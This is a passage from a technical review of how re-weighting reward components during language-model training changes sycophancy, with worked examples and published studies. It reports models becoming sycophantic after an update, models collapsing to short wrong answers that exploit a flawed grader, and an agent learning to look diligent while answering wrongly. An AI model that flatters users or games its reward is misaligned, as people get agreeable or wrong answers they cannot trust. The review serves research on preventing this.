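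Li and colleagues give detailed results for one game, *Undercover Agent*. The reward-only policy had a score of 27.4 and 106 for violations, while the ethics-only policy had 18.0 and 84. They report that shifting weight from one policy to the other moves behaviour in the expected direction. This is a direct example of changing weights without new feedback or training, but it works only if the developer has already trained both policies.

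Re-weighting may not offer a very good range of trade-offs, however. The language model that supplied the recordings scored 24.9, with 91 for violations, when prompted to behave ethically. A point halfway between the two trained policies would be worse on both measures, with a score of 22.7 and 95 for violations. This comparison is uncertain because the prompted model's scores varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of nearly seven.

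### Changed signals in deployed chatbots

The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

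Adding a reward component can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the existing weights stay the same. Suppose the primary signal and the new one are uncorrelated, vary equally among replies to the same prompt, and both have a weight of 1. The standard deviation of their sum is √2 times that of either signal. If the training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, the primary signal's effective weight falls from 1 to 0.71. Without that division, its weight stays at 1, but a new signal that favours agreement can still outweigh it.

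OpenAI did not describe how it combined the signals, and it published no controlled test, such as a version of the update trained without the thumbs data. It is therefore unclear whether the thumbs data caused most of the problem or only some of it. The fix doesn't show this either, because OpenAI edited the system prompt and then restored the previous model instead of retraining with different weights.

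In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI promised to refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI then scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses from the faster model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

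The measurements on real traffic are stronger evidence than a lower score on the training signal alone. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report how much of the improvement came from the new signal or whether the signal made the model worse in other ways.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows why removing a signal may not be enough. It explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Users who chose this personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

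The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with that prompt. OpenAI found many goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and described a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples for later models. It therefore removed the reward signal and also filtered the training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which kept the habit until OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. Setting the weight on a reward that favors sycophancy to zero could fail in the same way if the new training run starts from a reference policy that has learned from flattering answers.

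### Changed weights or new detectors?

In most of these cases, a new detector or signal came first, and only some comparisons isolate the effect of changing its weight.

| Evidence | What the developers added | Comparison that changes weights alone | Retrained for each setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadatos and Freedman | A sycophancy probe | Zero against one positive weight | No |
| *Pressure, What Pressure?* | Five reward terms and new prompts | Each term at its usual weight or at zero | Yes |
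| *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* | Scores based on the model's own answers, and one based on labels | Six settings of three weights | Yes |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Classifiers for harmful actions | Different values of α | No |
| Li and colleagues | A reward policy and an ethics policy | Different shares of the two policies | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | A signal from users' clicks | None | Yes |
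| OpenAI on GPT-5 | A sycophancy score | None | Yes |
| OpenAI on goblins | Nothing; it removed a signal and filtered data | None | Yes |

The truth-serum runs are the best test of retraining at new weights, and the probe experiment is the closest to correcting a finished chatbot. Unlike Williams's work, neither started with weights fitted to human preferences. None of these studies included the experiment he proposed, which would change only the fitted sycophancy weight and then measure both sycophancy and answer quality.

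## What goes wrong when a component does not measure what its name says?

Changing a weight reduces a trait only if the component it applies to measures that trait in the policy's replies. The candour score in the flu example was deliberately made faulty, but faults in real components are harder to see. Components may overlap, reward length instead of quality, or become inaccurate on replies unlike their training data. Even accurate components can give a wrong answer a high total reward if high scores on the easy ones outweigh a low score for correctness.

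### Components that share a cause

In Williams's system, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same responses on every principle. A long, polite response can look more helpful, detailed and empathetic at once, and some of the judgements were fairly strongly correlated. By the covariance rule, raising the weight on one of these correlated components also raises the scores on the others.

Overlap also makes the fitted weights unreliable. Suppose a regression on 1,000 comparisons gives helpfulness and detail a weight of 0.2 each, with the same score spread and curvature as in the earlier examples. If the two components are uncorrelated, each weight has a standard error of 0.07. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.16, because few responses score high on one component and low on the other. Noise alone would then give a component with a true weight of 0.2 a negative weight about one time in nine,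 and a developer could mistake this for a real preference and try to correct it.

Sycophancy correlated only weakly with Williams's other principles. That makes its negative weight more believable, and changing the weight should have little effect on the other scores. But the weak correlation doesn't prove that the component measures sycophancy. Scores based on exclamation marks might also be uncorrelated with the other principles. A good sycophancy score should even correlate somewhat with factuality on prompts where the user is wrong, although a dataset with few such prompts would hide this. The paper prints the judge's prompt with a blank for the principle, so readers can't check the exact question GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about sycophancy.

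Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how overlap can affect a trained policy. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a public reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The largest penalty cut the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model penalized for length leaves out its caveats.

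The length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in these runs, but length and sycophancy can be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, and a sycophancy penalty could make replies longer. The link disappeared when the researchers measured sycophancy using separate yes-or-no verdicts from the models, so it may depend on the measure.

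As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the new policy's own replies, whichever of these the developer meant to change.

### Scores distorted by length and repetition

Besides merging, Tsoi and Dönmez studied whether a developer can predict which objectives conflict. Before training, they measured the conflict rate, which is the share of response pairs in which two objectives favour different responses, and the score correlation. For the correlation, they had the reference policy answer 400 prompts, scored each answer on both objectives with ArmoRM, and correlated the two sets of scores.

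They then trained policies for helpfulness and one other objective at five or six weightings. People rated the responses in the HelpSteer dataset, and GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. The last column counts the weightings at which the trained policy beat the reference policy on both objectives.

| Dataset | Objective paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
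|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All 5 |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All 5 |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer | Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

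(The counts seem to leave out very small gains, since the appendix shows a few more of them.)

The measurements worked well on HelpSteer. Objectives with a high correlation and a low conflict rate improved together, and the pair with the most conflict showed a clear trade-off. On UltraFeedback, the correlations were almost as high, but every policy scored below the reference on the second objective. A developer would naturally conclude that helpfulness and honesty conflict, and might look for a compromise weight.

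Another possible explanation was that the replies were long and repetitive. The UltraFeedback policies averaged up to 970 words per reply, against 234 for the reference policy, and around nine in ten replies repeated some four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez generated new replies from the same policies with settings that discourage repetition. Average length fell by 59%, and both scores rose sharply, by 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.13 for the second objective. The policies trained for honesty and for following instructions now scored higher on both objectives, at every weighting, than a reference policy that used the same settings. Those trained for truthfulness scored higher on helpfulness but still lower on truthfulness.

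So for two of the three pairs, most of the apparent conflict came from how the policies generated text. The new settings also changed the wording and content, so it is unclear whether ArmoRM had given good content low scores for being repetitive or the new replies were better. The HelpSteer replies also became about half as long and far less repetitive, and their scores hardly changed. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings may follow length more closely than people's do, and that HelpSteer benefits from rating verbosity separately. They trained each policy only once, and ArmoRM had been trained on both datasets, so it may share the datasets' biases.

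Generating replies again under different settings can catch this fault without training or feedback. If the apparent trade-off disappears, changing the weight would have been the wrong fix. Determining the cause requires a second judge that didn't learn from the same ratings.

### Small weights, large weights

A component can be accurate on the reference policy's replies but badly wrong on the replies that a large weight produces. This happens when a few replies get scores that are far too high, or when errors grow as the policy moves away from the component's training data. Errors that follow a bell curve and are independent of true quality don't cause this problem, because under the formula for the ideal policy, true quality still rises with the weight, only more slowly than the score.

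Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023 with the kind of test that Go and colleagues later used, which treats one reward model's scores as the true quality. With best-of-N, true quality followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b depend on the reward model that selects the replies. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at d = a/b.

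*PIRA* (2025) sorts later remedies into those that limit how far the policy can move and those that make reward models more robust, for example by combining the scores of several models. Williams expected a set of components to resist over-optimisation in much the same way as a group of reward models, but didn't test this. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that the models in such a group often share systematic errors. Williams's components all learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they could all share any blind spots it had.

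A flaw that hardly matters at first can come to dominate training on a combined reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader. At first, fewer than 1% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were negative. After training with equal weights, 99.9% were, and the model solved only 2.6% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone.

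Lowering the weight on the flawed reward did not reliably prevent the collapse. With a weight of 0.1 on that reward and 0.9 on correctness, the collapse came later but was just as complete. A four-billion-parameter model trained with the same weights did not collapse and solved 61.6% of the problems, so a weight that is safe for one model may still cause another to collapse.

GRPO contributes to the problem. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard problem, none of them correct and one of them negative, and only the negative answer gets any reward. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that answer is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average whether its weight is 0.1 or 0.5, so the weight has no effect on the hardest problems.

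Changing weights can also destabilise training. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models wrote formal descriptions of processes and received rewards for three kinds of quality. One 3:1:1 weighting appears to have pushed a model into a narrow set of outputs, most of which broke the formal rules. In another run, extra weight on pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy a description is to understand) raised pragmatic quality by 0.023 but lowered syntactic quality by 0.079.

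A developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much the policy changes and by checking replies from the new policy as the weight rises. The original test set can't reveal this fault because it contains few or none of the replies that the component scores wrongly.

### Good behaviour, wrong answers

A weighted sum lets a policy make up for a wrong answer with high scores elsewhere, even if every score is accurate. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its main reward was F1, which measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. It also got a bonus for using words from the passages it retrieved, and penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

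After 500 steps, the model answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The model had learned to produce replies that looked diligent without being correct. Training collapsed at step 1,302 and, after Verma doubled the maximum reply length, again at step 1,416. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain because the project's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset.

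Suppose a correct answer earns 1, plus a separate reward for behaviour. Careful searching finds the correct answer 30% of the time and earns 0.1 for behaviour after the search penalties, so its average reward is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A quick answer is always wrong but earns 0.5 for behaviour, so the policy learns to give the quick wrong answer.

Verma's solution is a gate, which makes the behaviour scores count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

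reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour scores)

The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the example, the quick answer now gets no reward and the careful approach averages 0.32. In a later comparison, training did not collapse when the reward lacked the gate, but the results were worse.

If almost every answer is wrong, the gate keeps blocking the behaviour scores and the model learns nothing from them. Verma recommends training on example answers first in such cases. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a failed attempt with 20 searches is penalised no more than one with two.

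A simplified version of the model in *Multi-Reward Hacking* shows why choosing better weights is a poor substitute for a gate. Suppose a short answer always gets the brevity reward but is never correct, while a long answer never gets the brevity reward but is correct with probability ρ. The long answer has a higher average reward only if ρ times the correctness weight exceeds the brevity weight. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the short answer has the higher average reward on any problem where long answers are correct less than one time in nine.

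In the gate from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer under 200 tokens earns 1. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
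| Brevity gated by correctness | 58.1% | 175 |

The model learned to give a bare guess under both weighted sums. The gate made replies 44% shorter and lowered accuracy by about five points. A gate like this still lets a developer change the weight on brevity later without rewarding short wrong answers.

But a gate restrains only the replies that fail. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) note in *CONCUR* that when all the replies to a prompt are correct, only the gated scores distinguish them, and standardising magnifies tiny differences. In their example, one of eight correct replies has a length score 0.01 below the others. Its final score is −2.47, lower than the −1.87 that a wrong answer gets in a group that is half correct.

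Setting the weights on the gated scores to zero raised a four-billion-parameter model's maths score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. Leng and colleagues instead adjust the gated scores so that they treat all replies with a perfect main score alike and never favour a reply with a worse main score over one with a better main score. This adjustment raised the maths score by 7.4 points and the writing score by 6.3.

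For the flu patient, a gate could withhold the reward for pleasantness until the medical facts are right. Excessive praise of a poem is harder to gate because there is no correct answer to check. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need a correct answer. It doubles a component's scores below a threshold of zero, which increases the penalty for bad replies, and takes a logarithm above it, so that further gains count for less and less. When the researchers did this to the harmlessness score of a small Gemma model, an AI judge found the new policy's replies less harmful in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with no loss of helpfulness. A developer could treat a sycophancy score the same way if its very low scores are reliable.

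### Building a component to throw away

*ODIN* (2024), by Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues, describes a reward model built so that developers can discard one component without another still rewarding the same quality. The reward model has two output heads on one shared language model, one for quality and one for length. Their sum learns to predict which response people chose. During training, the researchers also minimise

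|correlation of the quality score with length| − correlation of the length score with length

This moves the annotators' preference for long answers from the quality head to the length head. The researchers then discard the length head before reinforcement learning, which amounts to setting its weight to zero.

The paper reports that this design almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given length, the resulting policies also won more comparisons than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty. The same design could separate sycophancy from quality, but sycophancy is harder to measure than length, which a program can find by counting tokens. Every training response would need a reliable sycophancy score, and any errors in the scores would affect which preferences each head learns.

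Later methods have had mixed success. Zhao and colleagues alternate every eight steps between updating their length-based prediction of the reward and correcting the reward model, so that the prediction keeps up with the model's changes. Li, Cheng and colleagues' method had the lowest correlation between reward and length of any they tested, but at 0.468 it was only slightly below the 0.533 of an ordinary reward model.

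A low correlation between reward and length can also be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues retested the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled replies to all the prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer ones. Best-of-N compares replies to the same prompt, and its accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

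Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another trait. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome also depends on which policy the developer trains. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating or strengthening another.

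## How can new weights be chosen and checked without new feedback?

Existing comparisons can show how strongly annotators rewarded a trait, but not how much of it is too much. Somebody has to decide that the chatbot should agree with fewer false beliefs, and how many fewer. They can set a rule, such as "no more sycophantic than before reward training", or a limit, such as agreement with 10% of false beliefs. They can also read replies produced at several weights and choose the weight they prefer. Each method adds new information, even if nobody compares another pair of responses.

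When users have stated no preferences, Lu and colleagues automatically shift weight during training according to how much each objective's gradient contributes to overall improvement. This determines where training effort is most productive, but someone still has to decide how much sycophancy to allow.

### Turning a limit into a weight

Suppose the developer wants the highest possible score on the old objective, J, among policies that agree with at most 10% of false beliefs. The standard approach is to maximise

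J(π) − λ × (rate of agreement − limit)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the price of breaking the limit. It acts as a reward weight on not agreeing. At the solution, either λ is zero because the policy already meets the limit, or the rate of agreement equals the limit exactly.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual way to find λ. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

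new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured rate − limit))

In the example with three replies to the flu patient, the candour component scores every correction at 1 and agreement at 0, so its weight is λ. The chatbot starts by agreeing 76% of the time. With a 10% limit on agreement, a step size of 2 and full retraining after each step, the weight goes from 0 to 1.3, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.6, then settles near 3.3. This final weight also shows how much the old objective would rise if the limit were loosened, which is about 0.033 per percentage point.

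The method also works with several limits, each with its own multiplier. A developer could set separate limits for medical and relationship questions, so that a good average doesn't hide poor results on one topic. They could also limit how often the chatbot contradicts users who are right.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one preference model for helpfulness and another, the cost model, for harmfulness, then adjusted the multiplier using a moving average of the cost. They compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less gave too little priority to harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more gave too little to helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements.

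In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should produce the same ideal policy. The advantage may therefore come from reaching a value that the seven fixed weights missed, or from the path training took. The best-known result, a fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect either. It took three rounds of training, each with new human annotation, and the later rounds added prompts researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

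*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that Dai and colleagues' training also divides by 1 + λ, which keeps the whole reward from growing with the multiplier. The paper's own method replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit.

The update rule assumes that raising the weight lowers whatever the developer is measuring. If the developer measures the component's own score, as in Safe RLHF, the score can meet the limit without any improvement in the trait. If the developer measures the trait itself, a faulty component can make the weight rise indefinitely. For example, raising the weight on the candour component that rewards confident agreement would produce more agreement, and each reading above the limit would raise the weight again. A developer should cap the weight and treat reaching the cap as a sign that the component doesn't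 work.

### No more sycophantic than the reference policy

In the smallest correction that Shapira and colleagues derive, the limit is the reference policy's own rate of agreement, which spares the developer from choosing a number. For a prompt with a false belief, the penalty on agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βR) over the reference policy's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Reward training multiplies the total probability of agreement by m₁/Z and the total probability of correction by m₀/Z. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), which makes it equal to m₀.

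In the three-reply example with no weight on candour, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.39, so the penalty is ln(3.09), or 1.13. Applying this penalty lowers agreement from 76% to 50%, the reference policy's rate. If m₀ were larger than m₁, the penalty would be zero.

A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty, again a Lagrange multiplier, for all prompts with false beliefs. Like any single weight, it controls only the average across those prompts.

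The formula assumes that each reply either agrees or doesn't, and that training reaches the ideal policy. To use it, someone must also identify the prompts that contain false beliefs and have a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe like Papadatos and Freedman's, but warn that users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and that a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement.

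Even a fairly good detector can be falsely reassuring. Suppose it misses one in five of the agreeing replies to the flu patient. It then measures the reference policy's rate of agreement as 40%, when the true rate is 50%. The smallest penalty brings the detected rate back to 40%, but undetected agreeing replies aren't penalized and keep their reward advantage, so the true rate rises to 63%.

### Weights from reliability or a few examples

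Some methods weight each component by its estimated reliability. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate responses on ten safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. It then measures the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low when most responses get the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly. On one dataset, rules with higher entropy were less accurate at predicting human choices (correlation −0.96). *ENCORE* therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to exp(−entropy/2), so that rules with high entropy count for less.

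This needs no labels beyond the ratings used to train the reward model. On RewardBench's safety tasks, the resulting reward model scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to set the weights. Li and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy with it.

Entropy is a questionable measure of reliability in general. A rule that correctly separates equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses has the highest entropy a yes-or-no rule can have, so the formula would penalise a perfect component. Li and colleagues prove that high-entropy rules get negligible weight in ordinary training, but their proof covers only rules that don't rate the correct response above the incorrect one, and a rule can have high entropy without that flaw. The method also defines accuracy as agreement with human choices, so if people tend to choose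 flattering responses, a good sycophancy component will look inaccurate.

Another option is to infer the weights from a handful of comparisons by a new user, which requires a little new feedback. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with a large set of old comparisons. For each pair, they subtract a model's internal representation of the rejected response from its representation of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, and each direction becomes a reward component. Each component's weight is proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss measures how badly the component predicts the new user's choices.

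This raised a two-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on a preference test from 71.4% to 90.0%, using five comparisons for each of five qualities, such as humour or scientific rigour. But randomly chosen components, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from the new examples. Results were unstable with only three comparisons. The components also have no names, and Luo and colleagues did not examine each one, so a developer wouldn't know which rewards flattery.

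Each "user" in that test was a single quality with consistent labels, and real people are harder to learn from. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On two datasets of real people's choices, the personal part gave no reliable benefit. For new users with only five comparisons, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The method did recover personal preferences that the researchers had planted in the data, so it can find strong differences but may miss subtler ones.

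A few examples are therefore unlikely to be enough to choose a sycophancy weight. If people choose the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, a developer would need about 400 such comparisons for the result to be two standard errors from an even split. A developer who can collect only a few new judgements would do better to use them to check the detector.

### Forecasting a change from stored replies

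A developer can estimate what a new weight will do before training anything. The estimate needs a sample of replies from the old policy, with the component scores and a measurement of the trait for each. Each reply then counts in proportion to

exp(β × change in weighted reward)

and the forecast is the average of the trait with these counts. This applies the exponential tilt to the stored sample. As with the covariance rule, the developer calculates it for each prompt separately and then averages the results.

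Suppose 755 of 1,000 stored replies to the flu patient agree and 245 correct the mistake. Raising the candour weight from 0 to 1 makes each correction count as 2.72 replies, so the 245 corrections count as 666. The forecast rate of agreement is 755/(755 + 666), or 53%, which matches the exact answer.

As the change grows, the forecast depends on a smaller part of the sample. The effective sample size is the number of equally counted replies that would be about as informative as the sample. It equals the squared sum of the counts divided by the sum of the squared counts.

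| New candour weight | Count for each correction | Forecast agreement | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 53% | 79% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 29% | 47% |
| 5 | 148 | 2% | 25% |

The effective sample can't fall below about 24% here because all corrections have the same score. Real scores vary more. If the weighted change in reward, multiplied by β, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample is 37%. It falls to 1.8% at a standard deviation of 2 and to about 0.01% at 3. At that point, the result may depend on one or two replies out of thousands.

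A large effective sample doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because its size doesn't reflect replies missing from the sample. Suppose half of the old policy's replies are corrections that score 1, and almost all the rest are plain agreement that scores 0. One reply in 200 is an eloquent falsehood that also counts as agreement and scores 3. A sample of 100 replies misses these falsehoods about 60% of the time. For a weight increase of 2, a sample without them would give a forecast of about 12% agreement and an effective sample size of 63% of the full sample, but the true agreement rate would be 40%.

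*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find a Lagrange multiplier, λ, from stored replies without training. The method samples replies from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and a cost model, and estimates the average cost at any λ. It can use binary search because this average never rises as λ increases. With a 10% limit on agreement with the flu patient and a λ range of 0 to 8, the search would try 4, 2, 3 and 3.5 before closing in on 3.3.

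The multiplier is then used to re-rank complete replies or to guide each token. In best-of-N tests with two three-billion-parameter models, multipliers below the right value led to replies that exceeded the limit on harm, while multipliers above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For the Llama model the right value was about 0.6, and raising it to 2 made the replies only slightly less harmful. These test results are useful because the calculation is for an exponential tilt, which best-of-N only resembles.

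Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in λ. The bound shrinks with more prompts and more replies per prompt, but grows exponentially with the optimisation strength and the range of the scores. They warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. As a precaution, they suggest repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values of λ.

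Forecasts also fail when training doesn't produce the ideal policy. A run may stop early, have no KL penalty, or use an algorithm such as GRPO that rescales the rewards. One small training run can show how far off the forecasts are. If the forecast for a candour weight of 1 is 53% but the trained policy agrees 60% of the time, the change had only about 72% of the expected strength. With the same correction, the forecast for a weight of 2 rises from 29% to 42%. A second run could test whether the correction holds.

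### A sequence of tests

The developer should first choose how to measure the trait, before anyone has seen results that might influence the choice. The measure should use a different judge from the one in the reward component, and cover both users who are right and users who are wrong. The developer can test the judge on replies written deliberately to agree with the user or to correct them.

The judge also has to tell the relevant qualities apart. When GPT-4o-mini graded Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-N replies, its scores hardly changed with λ, although scores from separate reward and cost models changed clearly. Across all methods and settings, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so it seems to have graded overall quality both times. A judge like this could miss a fall in sycophancy or mistake a general improvement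 for one.

The developer should then train policies at several weights. These should include the old weight, because retraining alone can change the policy, and at least one weight beyond the intended value, where a reversal might begin. The forecasts are a better guide to spacing the weights than equal steps. The developer should also record each policy's KL divergence from the reference, since a larger weight may simply strengthen optimisation.

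Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose the sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs at the same weight. The difference between one run at the old weight and one at the new weight has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a 5-point fall could easily be chance. With four runs at each weight, the standard error is 2.1 points and the same fall is fairly convincing.

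The next check is performance on the old training metric. It should drop somewhat, and the curvature formula predicts roughly how much for the combined preference model. A much larger drop suggests a mistake, such as a reversed sign or a component on the wrong scale. This check is especially useful when a component's name doesn't make clear whether high scores are good.

Tests for side effects should cover at least length, confidence and factual accuracy on open-ended questions, along with any objective that often conflicts with the changed component. Reading some of the replies also helps, because a person may notice within minutes that the chatbot has become curt or evasive, even if no reward component measures this.

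The final test should use prompts that were not used to choose the weight, including new topics, longer conversations and beliefs that users imply without stating. Picking the weight with the best score favours scores that are good partly by chance. If eight policies are equally sycophantic and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the policy with the lowest sycophancy score will look about 1.4 points better than it is, on average. Testing the chosen policy on fresh prompts removes this bias, and including unfamiliar situations also shows whether the improvement extends beyond those the developer had in mind.

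### Would other weights change the conclusion?

If a total reward is also used to compare policies, the result may depend on the reward's weights. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) checked this in *GRACE-DS*, using a test environment for AI agents that build prediction models from tabular data. Their reward weights predictive performance at 0.55, code and process quality at 0.30, and planning at 0.15. They chose these weights before comparing the agents' ways of working, and measured the quality of the final predictions separately on hidden data.

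In one check, researchers reran the agents under 15 sets of weights, with 120 attempts for each. Average quality was 0.521 with the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 with the others. None of the overall differences was statistically significant, but the margins of error were about 0.05, so moderate effects remain possible. For one of the four ways of working, two alternatives did better than the original weights, by differences that were barely significant. These agents weren't trained on the reward, so changing the weights was less likely to affect their behaviour than that of a chatbot trained on it.

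The other check kept behaviour fixed and recalculated the reward for 3,360 recorded attempts with different weights. The original conclusion was that a higher reward does not guarantee better predictions, because agents told to maximise the reward raised it slightly while their predictions got worse. That conclusion still held after Tsymbalov and colleagues swapped the weights on performance and code. Across all sets of weights, the average correlation between reward and quality within a task ranged only from 0.05 to 0.24. They don't claim that the original weights are the best.

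A chatbot developer can do the second check with stored component scores. If the new policy has a higher total reward than the old one at a candour weight of 2 but a lower one at 1.8, the total reward is a poor reason to prefer it. The independently measured rate of false agreement is a better guide.
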